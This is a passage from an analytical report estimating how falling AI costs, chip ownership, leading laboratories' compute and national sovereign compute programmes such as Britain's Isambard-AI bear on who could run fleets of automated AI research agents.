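A fall in the cost of a given capability doesn't change a follower's position relative to the leader if both benefit equally. If the cost falls 13-fold, the leader and a follower with a tenth of its budget can each run 13 times as many AI researchers as before, so the follower still runs a tenth as many as the leader. Tabarrok (2026) makes a similar point about competition between companies in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, arguing that the threat from open models is smaller than it looks because the leading developers' models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given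 level of performance.

In practice the follower may fall further behind. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4-fold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If the leader's budget grew at that rate and the follower's stayed the same, a 10-fold gap would become 160-fold in two years, even though the follower's fleet would have grown 169-fold as costs fell at Epoch AI's estimated rate. The gap is unlikely to widen that quickly for long, because two more years of 4-fold growth would take Anthropic's spending from about $40 billion a year to $640 billion.

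A follower that depends on open weights may also pay more for the same work. If open models are four months behind in efficiency as well as ability, a workday-equivalent costs the follower about 2.4 times (13^(1/3)) what it costs the leader. At the slower rate, it costs 1.5 times as much.

Sales on OpenRouter show that a model's value depends on how capable its users need it to be. Zhang and colleagues found that a model among the best at its release typically lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and 96% within a year. Its weights had not changed, and newer models from other companies took about four-fifths of the lost share. In programming, where a better model can do more, the leading models' share of use halved in about nine weeks. In translation, their share did not fall, presumably because the older models were already good enough.

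Whether an organization can wait for the cost of AI research to fall probably depends on what it wants the research for. A state that wants to check the safety of a particular system, or a university that wants to answer a particular question, can wait until the work is cheap enough. A developer trying to build the best model can't wait in the same way, because by the time it can afford the research a leading laboratory is doing now, the laboratory will probably have made those discoveries and moved on.

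Falling costs could still narrow the gap if the leader reached Trammell's ceiling on parallel research. A follower would then catch up in research labour once it could afford enough copies to reach the ceiling too. But if the ceiling rose as quickly as costs fell, the follower would remain as far behind as before.

The fixed threshold determines when other actors could do research that only leading laboratories can afford today, and therefore how the number of capable organisations and states grows. The moving threshold determines whether those actors could keep pace with the leaders. If costs fall 13-fold a year, or even 3.4-fold, other actors will likely be able to afford many kinds of this research within a few years, but the fall gives a developer with little compute no advantage in keeping pace with the leaders.

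## Who controls and uses the world's AI chips

Falling costs help only those who can get chips. For automated research, control over what the chips run matters more than ownership. Five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI compute, while OpenAI and Anthropic, two of its largest users, own almost none.

### Owning, renting and deciding

The five largest owners are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, often called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. Epoch AI estimates that their combined share rose from 63% at the start of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Most of that was in TPUs, AI chips that Google designs.

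All of these companies except Meta are major cloud providers, which rent chips to others. Anthropic rents almost all of its chips. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by 30 June it had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Estimates of its total planned spending on compute range from up to $567 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) to roughly $800 billion in commitments (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

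The legal owner of a chip may be a company that exists only for one deal. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a new company, AI XPV Platform, which buys TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic decides what the chips run. A cloud company, Fluidstack, rents the buildings from their developers and leases the space to Anthropic.

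A laboratory doesn't always control the compute that runs its models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude on their own clouds, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that a developer may be unable to move the capacity used for such sales to research. That capacity made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. The parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory own plenty of chips but also need them for other businesses.

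### Compute at five leading laboratories

Epoch AI's most recent estimates for individual laboratories are for the end of 2025. They include all the compute a laboratory used for research, training and inference. The last column compares them with a world total of 16 million H100e.

| Developer | H100e (median) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
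| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.1 million | | 38% |

The OpenAI estimate is among the best supported. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of electrical capacity, which Epoch AI converted to H100e using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gives 1.64 million H100e. The Anthropic estimate is less certain because it starts from a 1.4 GW figure that OpenAI, a competitor, gave its investors. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders do not know how the parent companies divide their chips.

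The world total is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but data centres take time to install new chips. About 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The five laboratories together used 38% of the 16 million or 51% of the 12 million, so more than half of the world's compute was probably outside these laboratories.

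No equally careful estimates exist for 2026, but other figures allow a rough update. Chip designers shipped about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued through 2026 and chips began running one quarter after they shipped, about 42 million H100e would be running at the end of the year.

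OpenAI and Anthropic expect to grow faster than that. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects each to have more than 5 GW by the end of 2026. If all their new capacity were Nvidia GB200s, which provide about 1.2 million H100e per GW, they would have around 11 million H100e between them. That would raise their combined share from 18% to about 26% in a year.

### What the rest of the compute does

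Much of the remaining compute runs products largely unrelated to leading language models. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes renting chips to other companies and running its Gemini models for business customers. The other half goes to DeepMind and to services such as recommender systems, which choose the content and advertisements people see. Recommender systems used roughly half of Meta's compute in mid-2025.

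Epoch AI suggests that AI chips are also likely used by smaller language-model developers and companies hosting open-weight models, and for image and audio generation, biology and robotics, among other things. Cloud companies' own services running OpenAI and Anthropic models may account for up to another 5% of the world total.

How much of this could move to AI research depends on who controls it:

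- A company that uses its own chips can reassign them quickly if it accepts the lost income. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, so its recommender systems may have used around a million. That would be enough to run a large fleet, except on the least favourable assumptions about how many tokens the work takes, but Meta's advertising business depends on those systems.
- A cloud company that has rented out its chips usually has to wait for the contract to end. Until then, the customer decides what they run.
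- A company hosting open-weight models could use the same chips and the same models for research, but would lose its customers' payments.

If a tenth of the roughly 10 million H100e outside the five laboratories became available for research, they could run about 60 to 600 medium fleets at 1,700 to 17,000 H100e each, not counting the chips needed for their experiments. These chips are spread across many owners and sites. That would be a bigger obstacle to experiments that need thousands of chips working together than to running copies, because a single installation of a large open model needs only 8 to 64 GPUs.

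Leading laboratories also have compute that they could redirect. Dylan Patel estimates that they typically use 50% of their compute for research, 10% for developing models for release and 40% for serving customers. He expects the share for customers to shrink because laboratories will value faster progress more than the income it brings. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research took about 12% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research and development takes 60% of Anthropic's compute, as in Patel's split, that is about 7% of the total, so the company could expand automated research several-fold without buying more chips.

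### Dylan Patel's forecast for 2028

In August 2026, Dylan Patel predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028. He explained why in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*.

His main reason is that the two companies earn more from each chip, so they can outbid other buyers. A megawatt of compute usually rents for $10 million to $15 million a year. Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million a year from a megawatt, and can spend the difference on more compute. The two companies' combined revenue had reached $105 billion a year by August 2026, 3.5 times its level at the start of the year, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026).

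Owners with less profitable uses for their chips have a reason to rent them out. SpaceX competes with Anthropic through its own AI laboratory, yet it rents Anthropic a large part of its computing capacity. Dylan Patel says SpaceX has charged $25 million to $40 million per megawatt, far above the usual price.

The table shows his figures. The 2027 and 2028 shares are the midpoints of his ranges, and the 2028 share comes from his most aggressive scenario, in which the two companies reach about 100 GW.

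| Year | New compute worldwide | Share going to OpenAI and Anthropic | Their new compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 GW | 30% | 9 GW |
| 2027 | 50 GW | 45% | 22.5 GW |
| 2028 | 70 GW | 75% | 52.5 GW |

Including the 4 GW they had at the start of 2026, the two companies would have 88 GW, or 44% of a world total of about 200 GW. Their share of computing power would be larger, because newer chips do more computation per watt and the companies would hold a disproportionate share of them. If each watt added from 2026 onwards provides three times as much computing power as an older one, the low end of Dylan Patel's range, their share would be 51%.

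The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much of 2028's new compute the two companies take. If they took half instead of three-quarters, their share would be only about 41%.

Taking three-quarters would be expensive. Dylan Patel points out that almost anyone can rent Nvidia chips, download Kimi's weights and sell tokens at a profit at current prices, so open-weight models help other buyers keep bidding for chips. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to outbid them. But he expects most compute to rent for less than $20 million per megawatt at the end of 2027, so prices would have to rise very quickly after that.

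Anthropic's and OpenAI's known plans are also smaller. *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (Parekh, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, puts Anthropic's path at 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and just over 15 GW in 2028. OpenAI told investors it plans to have 30 GW by 2030. Even if OpenAI got there two years early, the two companies together would have about 45 GW in 2028, less than a quarter of the world total.

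However, these plans can change fast. In December 2025, Anthropic told investors it would spend $180 billion renting servers by 2029. By September 2026, it had signed deals worth up to $517 billion over about ten years, according to *IPO前的军备竞赛*, 龙's Chinese account of The Information's analysis.

Several developments could prove Dylan Patel wrong. Regulators could stop the laboratories from releasing their best models, or the laboratories could hold them back for safety reasons. Either would reduce what the laboratories earn from each chip and therefore what they can bid. Local bans on data centres could slow construction. Google, Meta and Amazon could refuse to sell so much of their capacity. Nvidia also benefits from keeping many customers, and Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI’s Real 100x* reports Patel's view that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is funding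 smaller cloud companies for this reason. An early test will be whether OpenAI and Anthropic take 40% to 50% of the compute added in 2027.

### Epoch AI's more cautious version

Epoch AI also thinks that the two companies' share will probably grow, but more slowly. In its illustration, they start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the world's triples. After t years, their share is:

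20% × (4/3)^t

This gives about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. Counting from May 2026, when Epoch AI published the illustration, the companies would pass 50% of the world total in the second half of 2029. Dean had earlier forecast shares of 15–20% for the largest two or three developers by the end of 2027.

Epoch AI emphasises that this growth can't continue indefinitely. Once a few laboratories use most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Quadrupling it every year would then require the industry to more than double its spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

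Epoch AI's version would be too cautious if the laboratories' revenue kept growing much faster than the supply of chips, and not cautious enough if demand for their models weakened. Its growth rates for the laboratories also rest on only a few years of data. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has to pay for its compute even if its customers leave. If they did, Anthropic would probably stop signing new contracts and might rent some of its capacity to others. But it could also use the idle chips for research, so a fall in demand would not necessarily reduce its research compute at first.

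Both forecasts are about who uses compute, and neither requires OpenAI or Anthropic to own it. Even if concentration increases, the hyperscalers could limit the laboratories by declining to renew their contracts.

### Compute at Chinese developers

The strongest open-weight models come from companies with far less compute than companies such as Anthropic. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) combined, according to Epoch AI. Dylan Patel estimates that the leading Chinese laboratories have at most 100 to 200 megawatts of computing capacity each, apart from ByteDance, which has considerably more.

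If their chips were as efficient as OpenAI's in 2025, 200 megawatts would power about 180,000 H100e, a tenth of what OpenAI had. That is more than enough to run a medium fleet. The fleet's experiments would need about 2,000 H100s if they resembled TasteVal's, but 200,000 if they resembled the NanoGPT speedrun.

American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, are one reason for the shortage. Dylan Patel says that China was adding 30% to 35% of the world's new compute in 2022 and now adds less than 10%. He attributes part of the difference to American investors' greater willingness to fund young companies. China's six leading AI companies also earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

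Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about a million H100e. This figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s into China in 2024. That many chips would help a few laboratories but would not bring China close to the American total. Nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad, so ownership may understate what they can use.

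China's own production is still small. Huawei, its main AI chip designer, shipped 132,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025, compared with Nvidia's 2.96 million. Dylan Patel expects Chinese factories to produce millions of chips a year by 2028, enough to add 5 to 10 GW that year. He thinks China could add 50 GW in 2029, including imports, but that this might match only 20 GW of American chips because Chinese chips are less efficient. Epoch AI likewise expects the gap to narrow little within two or three years, but is much less certain about later years.

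Moonshot was so short of computing capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Krywko, argues that a shortage makes publishing weights more attractive, because publishing lets a company use capacity that others have already built.

This helps Moonshot reach more users, but it does not give the company chips for research. It may free some indirectly, because users who go to another host no longer need Moonshot's chips. But unless Moonshot has an agreement with the host, it also loses the income from those users, which it needs to rent more compute. Whether developers in this position can keep pace with the leaders also depends on how much they can learn from the leaders' models.

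### How much a newcomer can rent

A newcomer can easily rent a few GPUs if it accepts the price, but renting a large fleet requires long contracts and strong financial backing. The table uses rental prices from late November 2026, $9.52 an hour for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300. It covers only running the models, not their experiments. Long contracts would usually cost less per hour.

| Purpose | GPUs | Cost per year | Usual way to get them |
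|---|---|---|---|
| One installation of Kimi K3 | 8 B300s | $760,000 | Hourly rental, when available |
| Medium fleet | 650–6,700 B200s | $54–560 million | Reserved capacity, often after a wait |
| Large fleet | 67,000–670,000 B200s | $5.6–56 billion | Contracts signed before construction |

Even well-funded buyers may not get chips quickly. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even though hyperscalers were expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026. In June, the reported wait for 1,000 GPUs was 12 to 15 months, which would delay even the smaller of the medium fleets, although the market may have eased since then.

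To build at the largest scale, a cloud company usually first needs a customer to sign a contract for several years, which it then uses to borrow money for chips and buildings. In April, Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 GW of capacity from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). A newcomer without reliable income cannot make a comparable commitment.

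It may be able to borrow on the strength of a supplier's credit. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025. The chip company Broadcom agreed to cover some of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stopped paying for its TPU systems, and Google gave similar support for the buildings. Lenders charged 5.75% on most of the debt that Broadcom supported and 8.5% on the part it did not, though some of that difference reflects the order in which lenders are repaid. Broadcom and Google helped because they profit when customers use more TPUs. They would probably be less willing to support a newcomer with no established product.

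Buying chips avoids dependence on a cloud company but costs far more at the start. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion upfront and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

Cloud companies can decline a newcomer's business or keep their chips for themselves, chip makers can put larger customers first, and governments can block exports or construction. At small scale, a refusal matters little because there are many other sellers. Smaller clouds and other owners, excluding the hyperscalers, Chinese companies and SpaceX, hold about a fifth of the world's compute, or 4 million H100e. But few sellers can provide hundreds of thousands of chips, so a refusal from two or three of them could prevent a newcomer from running a large fleet.

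A company that rents computing capacity can lose it even with a signed contract. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity under an agreement that runs until May 2029, but either company can end it with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's stock-market filing (quoted in Willison, 2026). A state that funds its own data centres can avoid this kind of cancellation, though most states would still have to buy the chips from foreign companies.

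## National computing programmes as possible research operators

A sovereign compute programme is a state's effort to own, fund or control AI computing capacity under its own jurisdiction. Outside the United States and China, Britain and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) each have a government-backed machine that could probably run about a medium fleet of open-weight research agents, and Poland has one that could run a small fleet. All three machines already have other uses, and none has automated AI research as a stated purpose.

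### Three tests of sovereignty

How far a state controls a machine depends on where the machine is, who owns and operates it, and who can cut off its chips, software or updates.

A state can most easily enforce its laws within its own territory, where it can inspect a data centre or order the staff to stop a job. But if a foreign company operates the machine, that company's government may also claim authority over its use. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) explains that international law lets a state claim authority over its own companies even when they act abroad. Whether this gives the state real control depends on its power to enforce the claim and on the company's cooperation.

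One dataset covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operate 18% of the projects, but these make up 48% of the total investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share by value is 56%. The operator is unidentified for 36% of the total value. If we leave that part out, the American share of the total rises from 48% to 75% (48 ÷ 64), while companies from the host country have about 17%. Data collection ended in 2024, and investment is only a rough guide to compute, but it is clear that local data centres often have foreign operators.

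Almost every state outside China depends on American technology for its computing programme. States that build their own data centres to avoid American cloud companies usually fill them with American chips. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45% of the infrastructure projects in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of 185 government-backed AI projects by the American think tank CNAS. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any sovereign compute project outside China doing without American technology in the near term.

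For a research project lasting a few months, the operator matters more than the chip supplier, because the operator can stop a job immediately. If the supplier refused to sell more chips, the installed ones would keep running, though repairs and software updates would become harder over time.

Open weights remove one dependence, because nobody can withdraw a model that a state has already downloaded. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two most powerful models for all customers worldwide. The US Commerce Department had used export controls to force the withdrawal, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. A government running Kimi K3 on its own machines would have kept access to its model throughout. Hazell (2026), in *UK Sovereign AI*, calls the withdrawal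 a "warning shot" for Britain.

### Counts of countries that host AI compute

Researchers at Oxford counted the cloud regions (groups of linked data centres) of nine large American, Chinese and European cloud companies. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 regions, spread across 33 countries, had AI chips. Twenty-four of the countries had chips suitable for training models, and the other nine had only chips suited to running them. Brazil was the only South American country of the 33, and South Africa the only African one.

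*人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), the Oxford researchers' paper, uses three levels: the territory, the nationality of the data centres' owners and the nationality of the chip vendors. The count of countries falls when ownership is included, because only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have AI data centres on their own soil that belong to their own cloud companies. The census leaves out small local providers, government supercomputers and companies' private machines, so some other countries may have more compute under domestic control than it suggests.

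An earlier pilot study, described in the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, found cloud regions in 39 economies in 2023. This count is higher than 33 because it includes regions without AI chips. Only 13 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, hosted public cloud compute suitable for training advanced models.

Both studies record whether a type of chip is available in a country but not how many there are. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that in March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the computing power in its dataset of AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. If the remaining 10% applied to all the AI compute running at the end of 2025, other countries would have had about 1.6 million H100e, enough to run at least 90 medium fleets. Much of that compute belongs to American companies, however.

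### The European Union

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (JU), an EU body that buys supercomputers together with European states, manages two EU computing programmes. The AI factories are public supercomputers with support staff and training for users, while the planned AI gigafactories are much larger sites that private companies will lead.

EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists 19 AI factories and puts total investment in them and in European supercomputing at about €10 billion for 2021 to 2027. Three of the factories, in Germany, France and Greece, use supercomputers from the existing programme (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Spain is upgrading a fourth, and the other 15 need new machines. In March, EuroHPC JU expected the factories to open gradually during 2026. The largest should eventually have about 25,000 AI processors each.

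Europe also has older machines, such as Italy's Leonardo, which has 13,824 Nvidia GPUs from the generation before the H100, according to EuroHPC JU. Each is roughly a third as fast as an H100, so Leonardo has about 4,500 H100e of compute.

The gigafactories would be far larger. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes a plan for four sites with at least 75,000 AI chips each and three with at least 100,000 each, or at least 600,000 in total. If each chip matched a B200 (2.5 H100e), 600,000 chips would provide 1.5 million H100e. That is slightly less than OpenAI used at the end of 2025, and enough to run a large fleet under all but the least favourable assumptions.

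None of these sites exists yet, and the EU has not chosen who will build them. EuroHPC JU planned to select the builders in early 2027 and expected the sites to begin operating within the following 18 months, according to its *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). In November, it moved the deadline for one group of tenders to 4 February 2027 because some states needed more time to commit money, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). That group covers up to four of the sites, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. The sites are therefore unlikely to be running before the second half of 2028.

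The funding is also uncertain. DW (2026) reports that €10 billion of the planned €30 billion would come from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors. Open Future finds that only about €1 billion of EU money is firm. Member states should match it, and the rest depends on an EU budget they have not agreed on.

The public money will buy time on the gigafactories' machines, not the machines. EuroHPC JU says the sites will be used to train, adapt and run advanced models for researchers, public bodies and companies in the participating states. An EU government could use its share of the time to run research agents if the contract allowed it, but private investors will want paying customers for the rest. The gigafactories would pass the location test, but whether they passed the operator test would depend on which companies win the tenders.

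### Britain

The University of Bristol operates Britain's main public AI machine, Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. A smaller machine at Cambridge, Dawn, has 1,024 Intel GPUs. Together they form the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which opened in July 2025. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* puts the cost of the two at about £350 million by 2030.

Narayan (2026), a junior minister, confirmed in a written answer to Parliament titled *Artificial Intelligence* that neither machine had gained any chips by April 2026. Cambridge has since added another machine, Zenith, which entered early access in August, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*.

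The government plans to spend more than £1 billion expanding the AIRR twentyfold by 2030. The science ministry's *UK Compute Roadmap* (DSIT, 2025) gives the increase as 21 to 420 "AI exaflops", where one exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second. The starting figure matches the maximum advertised speed of Isambard-AI's chips, so 420 corresponds to roughly 110,000 H100e. Britain's public research machines would then have about 6% of the compute that OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

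The AIRR accepts universities, public researchers and small and medium-sized companies. Its rules would already allow some research with agents, because one access route covers new algorithms and "AI-assisted workflows". The limit is how much GPU time each project gets. The largest allocation on that route is 150,000 GPU-hours over six months, or about 34 GPUs running continuously. Kimi K3 needs 32 H100s, so a project with that allocation could run one copy of the model and would have almost no compute left for experiments. Companies on the Rapid Access route get at most 20,000 GPU-hours over three months, or about nine GPUs running continuously.

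Britain passes the first two tests with Isambard-AI, but the chips come from Nvidia and the servers from another American company, HPE. In June 2026, the UK government announced a £1.1 billion plan to support British AI chips and hardware, which might eventually reduce this dependence.

### The Gulf states, South Korea, Japan, India and Africa

The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the public investment in sovereign AI that CNAS could trace. The CNAS figures combine announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent, so they do not show how many chips either country has running.

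Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud, one of the UAE's working systems, has more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the B200. CNAS gives its budget as $3.54 billion, which must cover much more than the chips, because 10,000 H100e of new capacity costs roughly $300 million at Epoch AI's estimate of data centre costs. The system handles work for the government and regulated industries, and is meant to keep sensitive data within the emirate.

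A department of the Abu Dhabi government sponsors the system, but the American company Oracle runs the cloud. The system therefore clearly passes only the location test. If the American government told Oracle to stop a research project, Abu Dhabi would need Oracle's cooperation or staff of its own who could take over the machine.

South Korea's government supports companies that train Korean models from scratch. SK Telecom, a phone company, trained one of these models, A.X K1, on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200s in about 73 days. The model uses 33 billion parameters per token and its training text has about 10 trillion tokens, so one pass through the text takes about 2 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion), a third of what Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. This is a useful precedent because the people who ran the training already know how to keep many chips working on one AI project. But SK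 Telecom bought the chips itself, so the government would have to persuade or compel the company to lend them.

Japan's economy ministry runs a cloud programme that CNAS counts as sovereign infrastructure. India's official data centre policy calls for domestic facilities to protect national interests. Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of existing or planned projects without an identifiable American or Chinese operator in each of India, South Korea, Taiwan and South Africa. This does not prove domestic control, because many projects in the dataset have no identifiable operator at all.

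Programmes in poorer countries are much smaller. The University of Cape Town is building a shared AI machine with a grant of about $4.2 million. It expects about 100 users in the first year and 300 by the third. The grant could cover the rent of eight B300s, enough for one installation of Kimi K3, for more than five years at late-November prices. A few researchers could do a lot with eight B300s, but 300 users could not each run a group of agents on them.

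### From installed chips to fleets

The GPU in a GH200 has the same speed as an H100, and a Blackwell GPU counts as 2.5 H100e. This gives:

- Isambard-AI in Britain: 5,448 × 1 = 5,448 H100e
- Abu Dhabi's cloud: 4,000 × 2.5 = 10,000 H100e
- Helios in Poland, a university machine with 440 GH200s and 24 H100s: 464 × 1 = 464 H100e

In the example based on Kimi K2.6, each H100e delivers 0.6 to 6 workday-equivalents a day on well-specified software tasks. If Isambard-AI only ran copies of the model, it could deliver about 3,300 to 33,000 workday-equivalents a day on such tasks (5,448 × 0.6 to 5,448 × 6).

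Experiments also use chips, which reduces the number of workday-equivalents Isambard-AI could deliver. TasteVal's small experiments use about four H100-hours per workday-equivalent, or 0.17 of a chip running all day (4/24). Running the copies takes another 0.17 to 1.67 chips per workday-equivalent, for a total of 0.33 to 1.83. At that rate, Isambard-AI could deliver about 3,000 to 16,000 workday-equivalents a day.

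Research like the NanoGPT speedrun needs far more compute. A small fleet needs about 2,500 H100s to run both its copies and their experiments, or 25 H100s per workday-equivalent. At that rate, Isambard-AI could deliver only about 220 workday-equivalents a day.

| System | H100e | Running copies only | With TasteVal's experiments | With the speedrun's experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI (Britain) | 5,448 | 3,300–33,000 | 3,000–16,000 | 220 |
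| Sovereign AI Cloud (Abu Dhabi) | 10,000 | 6,000–60,000 | 5,500–30,000 | 400 |
| Helios (Poland) | 464 | 280–2,800 | 250–1,400 | 19 |

The last three columns show workday-equivalents per day. The UAE has about a sixth of Britain's population, but its machine could run a larger fleet than Britain's could. Poland's machine could run one or more small fleets if the experiments were small, but not if they were like those in the speedrun.

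The British and Polish figures are probably too high, because the chips in those countries' machines cannot calculate with four-bit numbers. The chips' memory also limits how they can run the newest models. If each installation of Kimi K3 takes 32 H100s, Britain's Isambard-AI has room for 170 and Poland's Helios for 14.

National supercomputers have an advantage for experiments. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* explains that Isambard-AI's design suits both training and running large models. Its chips are in one place with fast links between them, so an operator could use hundreds of them to test an idea on a fairly large model.

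### What keeps public compute from becoming a research fleet

Other users have already claimed much of the time. Britain's Sovereign AI Fund, which supports start-ups, received more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU-hours in its first three months, according to its *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI can provide about 48 million GPU-hours a year (5,448 GPUs × 8,760 hours), so these requests alone would fill it for about 17 months. The fund responded by doubling the time available to its start-ups, which makes the machine busier.

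In Europe, the rules for allocating computing time cause further delay. EuroHPC JU takes about four months to review an ordinary large project and six months to review the biggest ones, and then grants time for a year. Its route for scientific AI projects takes one month. A year-long grant gives a university some certainty, but a government that wants the machine before the year ends has to take back time already granted.

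A government may have no direct right to computing time on a privately owned machine. Epoch AI estimates that projects Nvidia calls "sovereign AI" made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but that companies rather than states own most of these systems. If the owner has rented its chips to foreign companies, a government that took them over would break contracts and might discourage others from building data centres in the country.

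A foreign supplier can also set conditions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that home governments may lead foreign companies to restrict or revoke access as relations between states change. An American export licence may limit who can use advanced chips or for what purpose, and a government that ignored its terms could lose later deliveries. HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, finds that "sovereign" cloud products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI give customers more local control but often just change the form of their dependence.

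Staff may be as scarce as chips. Supercomputer centres employ people to run the machines and help users with their software, but not usually teams of AI researchers who could direct thousands of agents. DSIT plans to train more research software engineers and set up national centres with expert support, which suggests Britain does not yet have enough of these people either. OpenAI's experience shows why staff matter, since its employees had to step in at least once in most of the longer tasks that its agents completed.

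Finally, somebody needs a mandate to use the machine for automated AI research. Many programmes have a specific purpose, such as Spain's 1HealthAI, a $97 million AI factory for health research. The official plans for the EU's factories and gigafactories, Britain's AIRR and the other programmes described here do not list automated AI research as a purpose. Britain's roadmap comes closest, because it includes the science of AI among the uses of compute and gives dedicated computing time to the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. But the institute's stated task is to assess models and their risks, rather than to build better models with a fleet of agents.

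### Reassigning a machine in an emergency

These obstacles apply in normal times. A government that believed its security depended on automated AI research might accept delays to other projects, and Britain's rules already provide for something similar. One of DSIT's principles for allocating the AIRR is "Acting fast in times of crisis", which covers public health threats and security emergencies. The government would not have to negotiate with a cloud company, because a British university runs the machine.

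The government might not need to cancel many projects. Time on the AIRR's three open access routes expires after three to six months, so if the government stopped approving new projects, much of the machine would become free within half a year. Longer projects would still use some of it, but the government could suspend them in an emergency.

The first agents could start much sooner. The AI Security Institute decides how to use its share of the AIRR. If that share were a tenth of Isambard-AI, or 545 H100e, the institute could run 17 installations of Kimi K3 and deliver about 330 to 3,300 workday-equivalents a day without displacing other users. The weights are free to download, and instructions for running the model on H100s are public, so a competent team could plausibly have a small number of agents working within weeks.

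Other governments would find this harder. EuroHPC JU's board includes the European Commission, 37 states and three private members, so one state could not easily claim time that belongs to all of them. It would have to rely on machines, or shares of machines, that it controls alone. Abu Dhabi could give its own department priority, but it would need Oracle to make the change.

Setting up a research programme would take longer than reassigning the chips, because the government would also need researchers who know which questions to give the agents, and enough experiments to test their answers. It could prepare at modest cost by storing the weights in advance, testing them on the machine and agreeing which projects to suspend. Even then, taking over all of Isambard-AI would give Britain only about 0.3% of the compute that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. That might be enough to study a particular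 danger or check another developer's claims, but not to match a leading laboratory's research.

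## How many organisations and states could run automated research

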